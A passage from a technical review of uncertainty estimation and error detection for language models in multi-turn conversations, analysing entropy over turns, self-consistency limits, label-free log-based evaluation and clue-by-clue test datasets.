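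Plenty of true text does not remove the problem. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove that, for most collections of possible truths, a detector that sees only correct statements cannot work out, even eventually, whether a model ever produces false ones. For example, suppose that in an endless list of statements, either all are true or exactly one is false. However many true statements the detector has seen, one that is missing so far may be false or may not have come up yet. If the examples also include false statements labelled as false, the detector will eventually see the false one if there is one, and they prove that detection then becomes possible for every countable collection. Both results concern unlimited data and worst cases, so they do not limit how well a detector can do on typical questions.

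### What each signal assumes

Every label-free signal therefore needs an assumption that links the model's outputs to the truth.

| Signal | Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, token entropy | true statements get more probability than false ones, and wording adds little variation | a false date that is common in the training text |
| Self-consistency, semantic entropy | correct samples agree, wrong ones scatter, and the request has one right answer | nine samples in ten name the wrong city |
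| Stated percentage | the stated number rises and falls with accuracy | the model gives 95% at every turn |
| P(True) | the model does not repeat its mistake when it checks the answer | one false belief produces both the answer and the verdict |
| P(Sufficient) | the model can think of the alternatives that the history leaves open | the model does not know that Bogor fits the clues |
| Agreement between different models | different models make different mistakes | both models learned from the same false source |

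The assumption of one right answer matters most early in a conversation, when the user has often not said enough. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a 2025 proof that signals based on agreement between samples or between models track missing knowledge, but the proof holds only for questions with no ambiguity. In the accompanying experiments, these signals performed close to randomly on ambiguous questions.

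### How entropy adds up over turns

To combine uncertainty over several turns, start with a user who sends the same messages whatever the model replies. Write R₁ to R_T for the replies and hₜ for the history before reply t. The probability of the whole set of replies is the product of the probabilities of each reply given its history. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over all the ways the dialogue could go gives the chain rule for entropy:

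H(R₁, …, R_T) = Σ E[ H(Rₜ | hₜ) ]

The symbol E stands for the average over possible histories. The total entropy of the dialogue is the sum of each reply's expected entropy given its history.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model's sampled answers split evenly between 1932 and 1937. The user then asks how old the bridge was in 1950. The model always subtracts correctly, so its second answer is 18 if its first was 1932 and 13 if its first was 1937.

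| How the system measures entropy | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample each reply with its history fixed | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Rerun the whole dialogue | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The dialogue has only two equally likely versions, so its total entropy is 0.69 nats, which is also what the chain rule gives. Adding the rerun entropies counts the same uncertainty twice. At turn 2 the two measurements differ by 0.69 nats. This difference is the mutual information between the replies, which is how much knowing one reduces the entropy of the other.

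Resampling only the latest reply therefore misses the model's uncertainty about the year it gave in turn 1, which also affects the answer "18 years". If the user had supplied the year instead, that uncertainty would not exist, and resampling the latest reply would be enough.

The total entropy of a dialogue averages over all possible histories, but a live conversation follows only one. Suppose a model gives reply A with probability 0.9, after which its next reply is certain, and reply B with probability 0.1, after which four next replies are equally likely. The total entropy is 0.46 nats, but the per-turn entropies sum to 0.33 nats in a conversation that goes through A and 1.71 nats in one that goes through B. The sum from a single conversation can therefore be far from the total, and in this example it is usually too low.

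### Users who react

Real users respond to what the model writes. If the model had said 1937, the user might have objected instead of asking for the bridge's age. Reusing the old message in a rerun would then create an unrealistic conversation. A rerun therefore needs a new user message, which in practice comes from a simulated user.

The sum also gets more terms. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the sum for agents, which are models that use tools as well as talk to people. The total is the uncertainty in the task and the user's opening request, plus two terms per turn: the entropy of the agent's action given the history, and the entropy of what comes back, such as a user's message or a database record.

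The agent's probabilities give a poor estimate of that second term. Oh and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. They computed the average negative log-probability of the customer's messages, once with the agent's probabilities and once with those of the model that wrote the messages, and the two distributions differed markedly.

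The total entropy for the dialogue can't fall as turns are added, because each entropy in the sum is zero or more, whereas uncertainty about what the user wants can fall because the user's answers carry information. *Re-Search* (2026) gives an upper limit on this information gain for a game in which a model asks questions about a hidden solution. T questions with k possible answers each provide at most T × log₂ k bits. Identifying one of 20 equally likely cities therefore takes at least five yes-or-no questions. The limit holds even when the model bases its questions on earlier answers, provided that the hidden solution influences a question only through what the model has already seen. A question may also provide no information.

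A simple average over turns does not account for any of this, and it predicts failure poorly in tests. Oh and colleagues averaged three signals over the agent's own actions in two kinds of customer-service task. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed tasks from successful ones.

| Agent and task | Success rate | Negative log-probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
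| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

In the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed conversations than of successful ones. An agent can therefore become less uncertain as it goes wrong, like the model that settles on Chiang Mai.

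### Doubt inherited from earlier steps

In *UProp*, Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) try to include the uncertainty that carries over from earlier decisions. They split each step's uncertainty into an intrinsic part, the entropy given the history, and an extrinsic part, the mutual information with earlier decisions. In the bridge example, the intrinsic part at turn 2 is 0 and the extrinsic part is 0.69.

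The method runs a task ten times and draws ten samples at every step. It estimates the inherited (extrinsic) part from how much the samples at earlier steps differ from the decision that the run followed. On tasks in a Linux system, the average AUROC over five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best simpler method, which averages entropy over the steps. On questions that require several Wikipedia searches, it was 0.628 compared with 0.593. Leaving out the inherited part lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points, so the earlier steps contain useful information.

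The theory behind the score is weaker than the results. The paper presents the sum over steps as an estimate of the run's total entropy, but intrinsic plus extrinsic uncertainty at one step equals that step's rerun entropy. Adding these up for the bridge example gives 1.39, while the run's total entropy is 0.69. The two totals agree only when the steps are independent, and then no uncertainty is inherited. The extrinsic estimate also depends only on the spread at earlier steps. If the user followed the bridge question with an unrelated one about the boiling point of water, the true inherited uncertainty would be 0, but the estimate would not change. The score is safer to use for ranking runs than for measuring their entropy.

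Duan and colleagues also assume that the environment always responds the same way to the same decisions. That is reasonable for a computer's file system but not for a person, who may answer the same question differently on another day.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, question whether a conversation has a fixed division between missing knowledge and irreducible uncertainty. The earlier question about Canada's prime minister in 1920 left out the month, so a model that knows who held office when would split evenly between the two men, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the conversation stopped there, no amount of further training would remove this uncertainty, so it looks irreducible. But the model can ask for the month, which makes the uncertainty reducible. If the user doesn't know the month either, it becomes irreducible again. On this view, whether uncertainty counts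 as reducible depends on what the system can still do, and can change from one turn to the next.

### Iterative prompting

One definition of missing knowledge is the uncertainty that more observations would remove. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) gives the example of a teacher who has seen a student's answers to a very large number of questions. The teacher's only remaining uncertainty about the next answer comes from random slips, which more observations would not help predict.

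In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) try to distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that is choosing among several good answers. They put the model's earlier answers into the prompt, ask the question again, and compute a score from the outputs alone. A cut-off on the probability of a reply cannot make this distinction, because when many answers are correct, each may have a low probability.

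The idea is that seeing an earlier answer should not change what is true. A model that knows the possible answers has no reason to shift its probabilities, while a model that is guessing may take the earlier answer as evidence. A lower bound on missing knowledge follows from this idea in four steps:

1. Let Q be the model's joint distribution over two answers, Y₁ from the plain question and Y₂ from the question with Y₁ added to the prompt.
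2. Assume that under the true distribution the two answers are independent, with probabilities P₁ and P₂.
3. Measure missing knowledge as the divergence D(Q ‖ P₁ × P₂), the average, over the model's own answers, of the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the true probability. It is 0 only if the two distributions match.
4. Split the divergence into three parts, where Q₁ and Q₂ are the model's distributions for each answer on its own:

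D(Q ‖ P₁ × P₂) = I(Y₁; Y₂) + D(Q₁ ‖ P₁) + D(Q₂ ‖ P₂)

The last two terms depend on the unknown truth, but neither can be negative, so the divergence is at least I(Y₁; Y₂), the mutual information between the model's two answers. A system can compute this without knowing the truth. The next table applies the bound to four invented cases.

| Case | Entropy of the first answer | Mutual information | Is knowledge missing? |
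|---|---|---|---|
| Three kitten names, equally likely whatever name the prompt shows | 1.10 | 0 | no |
| Two years for the bridge; the model repeats the year in the prompt 90% of the time | 0.69 | 0.37 | yes |
| The model always says 1937, but the bridge opened in 1932 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Three kitten names, but the user asks for a different one the second time | 1.10 | 0.41 | no |

The method works in the first two rows. Entropy is higher for the harmless choice of names than for the missing fact, while mutual information is higher for the missing fact. In the third row, the model repeats a false belief. The divergence is infinite because the model puts all its probability on an answer whose true probability is 0. The bound is still 0, so a bound of 0 is no evidence that the model is right.

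The fourth row violates the independence assumption. A user who asks for another suggestion doesn't want the same name again, so a good second answer depends on the first. Such dependence is common in dialogue. To use the method in these cases, a system would have to keep the user's request fixed and add the earlier answer only as a possible answer to that request.

Interpreting the score also requires assuming that the probabilities move because the model doesn't know the answer. They can also move because the model copies whatever the prompt contains or gives way to a suggestion despite knowing the fact, as models sometimes do when users push back. The divergence for the pair of answers is then real, but it reflects how the model reacts to the prompt and is weak evidence about its original reply.

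The bound also assumes exact probabilities, but a system usually has only samples. In a small sample, unrelated answers can look linked by chance, so the usual estimate of mutual information is too high on average. By the standard approximation, the excess is about (r − 1)²/(2n) nats for r possible answers and n sampled pairs. With four possible answers, the excess is about 0.225 nats for 20 pairs and 0.045 for 100, so an estimate from 20 pairs may exceed the quantity it is supposed to bound from below.

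An ordinary conversation resembles iterative prompting because its history contains the model's earlier guesses. Yadkori and colleagues note that repeated prompting can raise the probability of a given output.

### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Training with answers might teach a model to recognise its confident mistakes, even if its outputs alone cannot reveal them. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) tested this on ten small open-weight models. The method needs labelled answers for training, but it shows what a model can learn about its own errors from them.

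The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without writing out any reasoning. Accuracy was the probability that a model assigned to the correct option. Output consistency was 1 − H / log M, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. It is 1 if the model gives all its probability to one option and 0 if it spreads it evenly. If a model gives 0.94 to one of four options and 0.02 to each of the others, its consistency is 0.79 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.94 if the first option is correct and 0.02 otherwise.

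Before training, the percentages the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). The researchers then trained each model, together with a simple read-out of its internal activations, to predict before answering how accurate it would be. On topics left out of training, the correlation rose to 0.73.

Whether the models' predictions followed accuracy or consistency depended on how close a question was to the training data. For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with true accuracy and 0.94 with output consistency. Predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, although true accuracy was far lower on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the arithmetic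 test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training set contained harder multiplications and easy sums, so the test questions were fairly familiar. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions followed consistency there too.

The order of learning fits this account. Predictions began to track consistency early in training, and accuracy only later and only on questions similar to the training data. When Yax and colleagues read the prediction from the middle of the network instead of the end, it still tracked consistency but lost most of its relationship to accuracy. They suggest that a model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth, so it cannot always distinguish a false belief from a true one.

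An earlier paper, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), reports better transfer between subjects, with training improving both calibration and ranking in new domains for two models. The results are compatible because consistency is a good proxy for accuracy wherever a model is usually right. In that study too, the trained models followed consistency when consistency and correctness pointed to different questions.

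Results from Yax and colleagues suggest that training on labelled answers from one subject will not enable a model to detect its consistent errors in another. They tested only small models on multiple-choice questions, however, and larger models that reason at length may do better.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Repeated errors limit how well any agreement signal can rank answers. An error that all samples support gets the highest possible score, so a correct answer can at best tie with it, and AUROC counts a tie as half a correct ranking. If u is the share of errors that all samples support, AUROC cannot exceed 1 − u/2.

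*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models on 100 trivia questions. All the extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of nine errors for one model and in two of eight for the other. Agreement could therefore score at most 0.78 and 0.88, and it scored 0.765 and 0.790. Stated confidence scored 0.956 and 0.937 on the same questions, so it must have contained information that agreement lacked. Seventeen errors are too few to establish how general this is. Mason and Anand found that stated confidence did worse than chance, though half of their questions had no answer.

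Larger models may not solve the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors that repeat across samples stay as frequent or become more frequent. Resampling therefore misses a greater share of the errors that larger models make. All four types of detector in the study performed poorly on the repeated errors.

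A second model can help, because models often differ in the errors they repeat. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty, as measured from the model's own samples. Even among these, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The comparison needs no reference answers, only a second model that can read the same history. It cannot expose a mistake that both models share, since the non-identifiability argument also applies to the two models' combined outputs.

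## Evidence from unlabelled conversation logs

A company that runs a chatbot can also use its stored conversations. Logs seldom record whether an answer was right, but they show what users usually want and how conversations usually end, so software can measure how far a new conversation departs from these patterns. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (Soroka, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) presents three measures based on this idea, which estimate what the user wanted, whether the conversation completed the task, and how uncertain a model is about its reply.

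They used five sets of conversations:

| Name used here | Content | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| General chats | real conversations between people and chatbots, from LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000 |
| Code | programming questions and debugging, from Code-Feedback | 1,000 |
| Insurance | synthetic dialogues between an underwriter and an assistant | 380 |
| Shopping | an agent that searches a web shop and buys a product | 351 |
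| Technical tasks | database queries, work in a Linux terminal, and questions to a knowledge base | 1,043 |

### What the method assumes about the logs

Soroka and colleagues assume that each conversation has one goal, so a conversation with several goals has to be split. They also assume that most users achieve their goal, which makes unfinished conversations outliers. They reason that anyone who reads a few transcripts will notice a system that fails often, so the method only needs to handle rare failures.

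The second assumption gives less protection than it might seem to. An ideal model of the logs would set the probability that a conversation is over to the share of similar conversations that ended at the same point. Suppose 10 customers in 1,000 ask to cancel an order, receive a false confirmation and leave. Only 1% of the conversations in the log have failed, but all ten ended right after the confirmation, so the model learns that such a conversation is finished. The method therefore misses failures that look like successes, although it can find those that leave a conversation visibly unfinished.

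### Grouping conversations by goal

The grouping procedure does not need to know in advance how many kinds of goal there are:

1. A language model summarises the user's goal in each conversation. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings.
2. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the summaries into groups. The researchers deliberately ask for too many.
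3. The language model reads ten summaries from each group and ten from outside it, then writes a description of the group.
4. The software picks the two groups with the most similar descriptions, and the language model decides whether to merge them. This repeats until the model has rejected every remaining pair.

Two runs produced very similar groups for general chats, shopping and technical tasks. The groups for code and insurance were less stable, probably because there are several sensible ways to sort those conversations. Coding conversations, for example, could be grouped by programming language or by type of question. As a baseline, GPT-4.1 labelled conversations one at a time. Its labels changed with the order of the data, and it gave all the shopping conversations the same label.

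The number of groups is harder to interpret. It roughly doubled when the researchers used all of each dataset instead of half, rising from 21 to 41 for general chats, from 20 to 43 for code, from 6 to 11 for insurance, from 4 to 8 for shopping and from 18 to 42 for technical tasks. The number of real goals is unlikely to double with the amount of data. The count may depend on the number of groups requested in step 2, which the paper doesn't report.

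The groups could help interpret a measure of uncertainty, though they do not measure it themselves. For example, twenty possible replies may be normal for a coding request but a warning sign for an order confirmation. Soroka and colleagues did not test this use.

### The end tag

To judge whether a conversation is finished, the researchers added an end tag after the last reply of each logged conversation and trained a model to predict it. For the four task datasets, they fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters on half of the conversations and kept the other half for testing. The training input was the conversation up to the user's last message, and the target was the final reply followed by the end tag.

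At test time, the model receives a conversation that includes its last reply but has no tag, and continues the text. If it writes the tag, the software labels the conversation complete. If it writes more turns, the software labels the conversation incomplete, and the extra turns may indicate what remains to be done. In theory, for a complete conversation c and one that stops early, c′,

P(end | c) > P(end | c′)

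This inequality does not provide a cut-off for a single conversation. In the published examples, the label depends on the text the model generates, which is often garbled. The fine-tuned models consistently produced an incorrect version of the tag, which for insurance was a single full stop. After one finished insurance conversation, the model wrote the full stop and then a few stray words, so the software labelled the conversation incomplete. Soroka and colleagues attribute the ungrammatical output to the small size of the models.

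For the general chats, an eight-billion-parameter chat model, without fine-tuning, summarised the remaining tasks or wrote an end marker if there were none. This is close to using a small model as a judge, although the paper's measures are presented as judge-free.

### How well it detects finished tasks

Nearly all the conversations in the four task datasets were complete, so the researchers created incomplete ones by cutting conversations off after a randomly chosen turn. They labelled 100 general chats by hand. The table compares accuracy with that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to act as a judge.

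| Dataset | 70B judge | 8B model, not fine-tuned | 8B model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chats | 0.43 | 0.74 | – |
| Code | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Insurance | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Shopping | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Technical tasks | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Fine-tuning helped greatly on shopping and technical tasks, where a small model matched one almost nine times its size. The tag also matters, because a model fine-tuned on insurance conversations without it reached only 0.70. The judge did better on two of the five datasets, insurance and code, so the paper's statement that its method matches or exceeds the judge holds only for the other three.

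On code, fine-tuning made the results worse, and the tuned model recognised only 12% of the complete conversations. Soroka and colleagues explain that many of these conversations solve the problem in the first turn and continue with follow-up questions, so another follow-up is always plausible. This also makes the test labels doubtful, because a conversation that the researchers cut after the first turn counts as incomplete even if that turn solved the user's problem.

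The small model's result for general chats is less impressive than its accuracy of 0.74, against the judge's 0.43, suggests. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 69 of the 100 hand-labelled conversations were complete, if "complete" is the positive class. A rule that labels every conversation complete would then have an accuracy of 0.69 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.82, the same as the small model's. With 100 conversations, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.74 is about 0.04, so the small model's lead over this rule could be chance. The judge did much worse than the rule, so it was a weak baseline.

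The larger problem is that most real failures do not look like a conversation cut off halfway. In one shopping example, a user wants non-toxic false teeth made of soft silicone for under $40. The agent opens a listing for Halloween fangs at $6.03 and clicks "Buy Now" without opening the description, features or reviews. The appendix marks this conversation as completed. The purchase may have been right, but the end tag does not show whether it was, because the transcript would end the same way if it were wrong.

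The appendix gives an insurance example the opposite label, marking the conversation as not completed, even though the assistant gives a full recommendation of $3 million per occurrence and $5 million in total, with reasons. Either the label is wrong or the cut came after the assistant had answered.

These results are good evidence that a small model can learn where conversations with a regular structure usually end. They provide little evidence about whether the replies were correct.

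### How a response tree works

For uncertainty, Soroka and colleagues use a response tree, the branching set of replies that a model would produce with at least a chosen probability α. Their appendix builds it as follows:

1. Generate one reply and record the most probable tokens at each position.
2. Wherever an alternative token has a probability above α, start a new branch with that token and let the model complete the reply.
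3. Repeat for every new branch until no alternative exceeds α or the computing budget runs out.
4. Count the leaves, which are the ends of the branches, and record the log-probability of the most probable branch.

More leaves or a lower best log-probability should mean more uncertainty. The paper's example is the question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Here is a small tree for that question with invented probabilities and α = 0.1. The model starts with "There are" 15% of the time, then continues with "3" in 70% of those cases and "2" in the other 30%.

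| Reply | Probability | Whole reply at least 0.1? | Every token above 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | 0.55 | yes | yes |
| "2" | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| "There are 3" | 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 | yes | yes |
| "There are 2" | 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 | no | yes |

The paper's main text defines the tree by the probability of a whole branch, which prunes "There are 2" and keeps three leaves. The appendix instead compares the threshold α with the probability of each token. This keeps "There are 2" as a fourth leaf, because "2" has a probability of 0.3 at its position. The best log-probability is ln 0.55, or −0.60, under both rules. The paper gives no value for α, so another team could not reproduce its leaf counts.

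### What the leaf count measures

The tree has three or four leaves but only two meanings, because "3" and "There are 3" are the same answer. A model that always answers correctly but words its answer in three ways would also have three leaves, as would a model that splits its replies between "3", "2" and "4". Soroka and colleagues argue that the number of leaves must be correlated with uncertainty, but part of the count reflects wording. Grouping the leaves by meaning, as semantic entropy does with samples, would remove much of this problem, and the tree already contains the probabilities needed for this calculation.

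Under the whole-branch rule, the leaf count can also fall to zero when the model is most uncertain. Ten replies with a probability of 0.1 each give ten leaves, while twenty with 0.05 each give none. The rule also excludes long replies, however sure the model is of their content. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a reply falls below the 0.1 threshold after 45 tokens.

The token rule can handle long replies, but the number of leaves grows with reply length. Six choices of wording that don't change the meaning, with two options each, can produce 64 leaves. The paper also mentions no length correction for the best log-probability, so this measure favours short replies.

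Soroka and colleagues published one example from each dataset, chosen from the 10% of conversations with the most leaves and the 10% whose best branch was least probable. The last column shows the number of branches multiplied by the probability of the best one, which is the largest share of the model's possible outputs that the tree could cover.

| Dataset | Branches | Best log-probability | Probability of best branch | Largest possible coverage |
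|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chats | 18 | −12.88 | 0.0000025 | 0.005% |
| Code | 53 | −6.46 | 0.0016 | 8% |
| Insurance | 34 | −5.05 | 0.0064 | 22% |
| Shopping | 19 | −6.72 | 0.0012 | 2% |
| Technical tasks | 26 | −0.67 | 0.51 | 100% |

In the general chat, the 18 branches together account for at most 5 in 100,000 of the outputs the model could have produced, so the tree is a poor approximation of the model's distribution. These are extreme cases by design, so typical trees may cover more. The probabilities also suggest that the researchers used the token rule, since the whole-branch rule would have required a threshold of about two in a million to keep any branch in the general chat.

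The technical example is hard to reconcile with Soroka and colleagues' description of technical tasks as the most challenging for their models. If they chose the least probable tenth separately for each dataset, about nine in ten technical conversations had a best branch with a probability above 0.51.

The trees in the examples appear to measure uncertainty about what follows the conversation, although the paper describes them as covering possible versions of the last reply. In the general chat, the conversation shown already includes the last reply, and the best branch begins a new message from the user. Its probability is tiny because a stranger's next question is hard to guess. The other best branches include fragments such as "It code" and "is end", and one consists only of a marker that ends the text.

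The small evaluation model also did not write the logged replies, so a high leaf count shows that a reply is hard for this model to predict, but the chatbot that wrote it may have done so with high confidence. Oh and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between an agent's probabilities and those of the simulated customer.

### No test against errors

Soroka and colleagues had no labels showing which replies were wrong, and they acknowledge this. They therefore report no AUROC or calibration error for response trees. Their quantitative support consists of two sets of correlations with the best log-probability:

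| Correlation of best log-probability with | General chats | Code | Insurance | Shopping | Technical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Number of leaves | −0.49 | −0.46 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.06 |

From the top row, they conclude that neither the best log-probability nor the number of leaves depends on conversation length, and they take this as evidence that the tree captures something more complex. The row does not support that conclusion well. In technical tasks, the correlation of 0.41 means that length accounts for about 17% of the variation in the best log-probability. Even if the researchers built trees for only half of each dataset, all five correlations would be more than two standard errors from zero. Longer conversations go with less probable replies in three datasets and more probable ones in the other two. The paper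 gives no figures for the relationship between length and the number of leaves.

Independence from length would be weak evidence that a signal is useful, because a random number is also independent of length. We might even expect a useful signal to vary with length, because Laban and colleagues found that models were less reliable when a task was given over several turns.

The bottom row compares two measures that should both reflect uncertainty. They agree moderately on general chats and code but hardly at all on insurance and technical tasks. The two measures could reflect different kinds of error, or one could be mostly noise. Only a comparison with actual errors would show which, and this was feasible because software can run a database query and compare the result with the expected one.

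The Papernotes summary *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* also lists the study's lack of validation against errors as a limitation. It lists the study under ICLR 2026 and describes the code as unreleased.

A company might also want one score for a whole conversation, but each tree covers a single point in it. Averaging scores over turns may not be the best way to get one. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* reports that a model trained on experts' ratings of whole dialogues estimated quality better than methods that only combined features of individual turns. Training such a model requires human labels, which log-based methods are meant to avoid.

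### Separating true replies from false ones

Logs can also serve as training data for an error detector. *HaloScope* (2024), by Du, Xiao and Li, treats the unlabelled replies of a deployed chatbot as a mixture of true and false ones:

P(unlabelled) = (1 − π) × P(true) + π × P(false)

π is the share of false replies. The method first estimates which part of the mixture each reply belongs to, then trains a classifier on those estimates. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on the method, reports that the method outperformed competing detectors by a significant margin.

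The equation alone cannot show which group of replies is false. If a chatbot is right in 70% of its replies about one subject and wrong in 70% about another, the unlabelled replies on each subject could fall into a large group and a small one. Treating the small group as false would work for the first subject but flag the correct replies for the second. Du, Xiao and Li expect π to be fairly small when most replies are truthful, which resembles Soroka and colleagues' assumption that most conversations succeed.

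*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a later method that adds a small set of replies labelled true or false. The detector uses these labels to identify which group of replies is true and which is false, so the method is no longer label-free.

Both methods are motivated by chat applications but treat the data as separate pairs of a prompt and a reply. The later paper explicitly assumes that the pairs are independent, but replies within one conversation are not, as the bridge example showed. A detector built on this model of the data has no representation of turns, so its results don't show whether it would catch an error inherited from an earlier turn.

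### Unusual inputs

A model's answer may also deserve less trust because the question is unusual. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, call this property atypicality and point out that confidence alone does not separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. In their experiments, predictions on atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. Accounting for atypicality improved uncertainty estimates for image classifiers and language models. It also improved a skin-lesion classifier's performance across skin-tone groups without using patients' group labels.

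*Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration* (2024) applied the idea to medical questions. It adjusted the stated confidence of models such as GPT-3.5, using scores for how unusual each patient's case was. This lowered expected calibration error on every dataset tested. The scores did not come from conversation logs, and neither study tested dialogue.

A version for dialogue could embed each new conversation and measure its distance from the nearest group of logged ones. Soroka and colleagues report a similar measure, the average distance between conversations and the centre of their group. For new conversations, this ranged from 0.51 for insurance to 0.87 for technical tasks. They used these figures only to check that new conversations fitted the existing groups, not to predict errors.

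In all five datasets, the new conversations were closer to their group's centre than the training conversations were, which is unexpected because k-means places the centres to fit the training data. This may be because merging groups left some training conversations far from the combined group's centre, while each new conversation was assigned to the nearest centre. If so, the distance partly reflects how the groups were formed, and a system that used it as a warning sign would need to correct for that.

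Even a good distance measure would miss common mistakes on common topics. For example, a model that defaults to Chiang Mai when asked to name a city in Southeast Asia will do so in typical conversations. Atypicality is more promising for questions on subjects that the chatbot has rarely handled.

### Counts from training text

A model's training text is much larger than any store of conversations, and it also needs no labels. The reasoning is that a model learns a fact less reliably if it appears rarely. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, used such counts to decide when a model should look something up. They searched the four trillion tokens of text behind OLMo 2, an open model family, in two ways:

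- Before the model answers, software counts how often the names in the question occur. If the average is below 1,000, the model receives search results first.
- After each sentence, a small model extracts pairs of names that the sentence links, such as a film and its director. If a pair never occurs within the same 1,000 tokens of training text, the system searches for evidence and the model rewrites the sentence.

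With the 13-billion-parameter model, 41.7% of answers on one set of multi-step questions exactly matched the reference, compared with 29.7% for the best competing method. On a second set, the figures were 35.0% and 29.7%. The OLMo text also worked as a substitute for the undisclosed training data of other models. GPT-5-chat, for example, gained 8.7 and 5.5 points on the two sets. These gains reflect both the warning and the search results, so they do not show how well the counts alone rank errors.

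As Min and colleagues note, the evidence from pairs of names is one-sided. If two names never appear together, the model probably had no basis for linking them, but text that does contain both may describe a different relationship. For example, a passage that mentions both a film and an actor does not show that the actor directed it. The average count used before answering can also miss a rare name when the question includes a common one. If a question names Indonesia, with an invented count of 50 million, and an obscure film director, with a count of 20, the average is about 25 million and triggers no search, although the director is the likely source of error.

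Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether the frequency of a question's or answer's wording in the training data could signal errors. They used a seven-billion-parameter model with a public training text of 1.3 trillion tokens, and counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from the questions and answers appeared in that text. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, the frequency of the question's wording had an AUROC of only about 0.6, and the model's token probabilities did better on all three datasets. Very common answers were often wrong, perhaps because the model was repeating stock phrases.

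They then trained classifiers to combine the counts with token probabilities, which requires labelled answers. Accuracy on balanced sets of right and wrong answers rose from 0.773 to 0.781 on TriviaQA and from 0.712 to 0.728 on CoQA with a simple decision tree. On NQ-Open, it rose from 0.588 to 0.727. That gain is partly due to a poor baseline, because a single cut-off on token probability had already reached 0.642. Results on NQ-Open also varied widely between runs.

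Min and colleagues tested their method on separate questions, not dialogue. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues included conversational questions from CoQA but counted only the words in the current question. They found no measurable relationship between the frequency of those words and correct answers on CoQA. Leaving out the conversation history may partly explain this. A question such as "What did she do next?" consists of common words whoever "she" is, so their frequency doesn't indicate how accurately the model can answer questions about her.

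## Experiments in which information accumulates turn by turn

To test whether a signal follows the information a model receives, researchers need dialogues in which they know what each turn adds. The city game comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, who built dialogues in which every turn adds a new clue and the model can make a complete guess after each one. They avoided maths problems split across turns, because an incomplete problem often has no answer to mark.

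### Building the dialogues

In two of the study's four datasets, the opening question leaves many answers possible, and in the other two it has a single answer that is hard to work out from the early clues.

| Dataset | Task | One answer from the start? |
|---|---|---|
| 20Q | name an object from answers to yes-or-no questions | no |
| GUESS | name a city from answers to open questions | no |
| GRACE | answer a quiz question whose clues become more specific | yes |
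| TRICKME | the same, with questions written to make models confidently wrong | yes |

One question in the GRACE dataset asks for the surname Coltrane. Its first clue describes a musician who arranged excerpts from Stravinsky's *The Firebird*, and its last makes the answer obvious by describing the saxophonist who recorded the album *Giant Steps*. *GRACE* (2025), which introduced the dataset, also collected human players' guesses after each clue.

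Zhang and colleagues made the 20Q and GUESS dialogues themselves. Two models playing an ordinary question game can waste turns on irrelevant questions, so they used a procedure called Hinter-Guesser:

1. The hinter, a language model that knows the secret answer, gives a helpful clue that does not make the answer obvious.
2. The guesser names its best guess and indicates whether other answers still fit the clues.
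3. The dialogue ends when the guess is right and the guesser indicates that nothing else fits.
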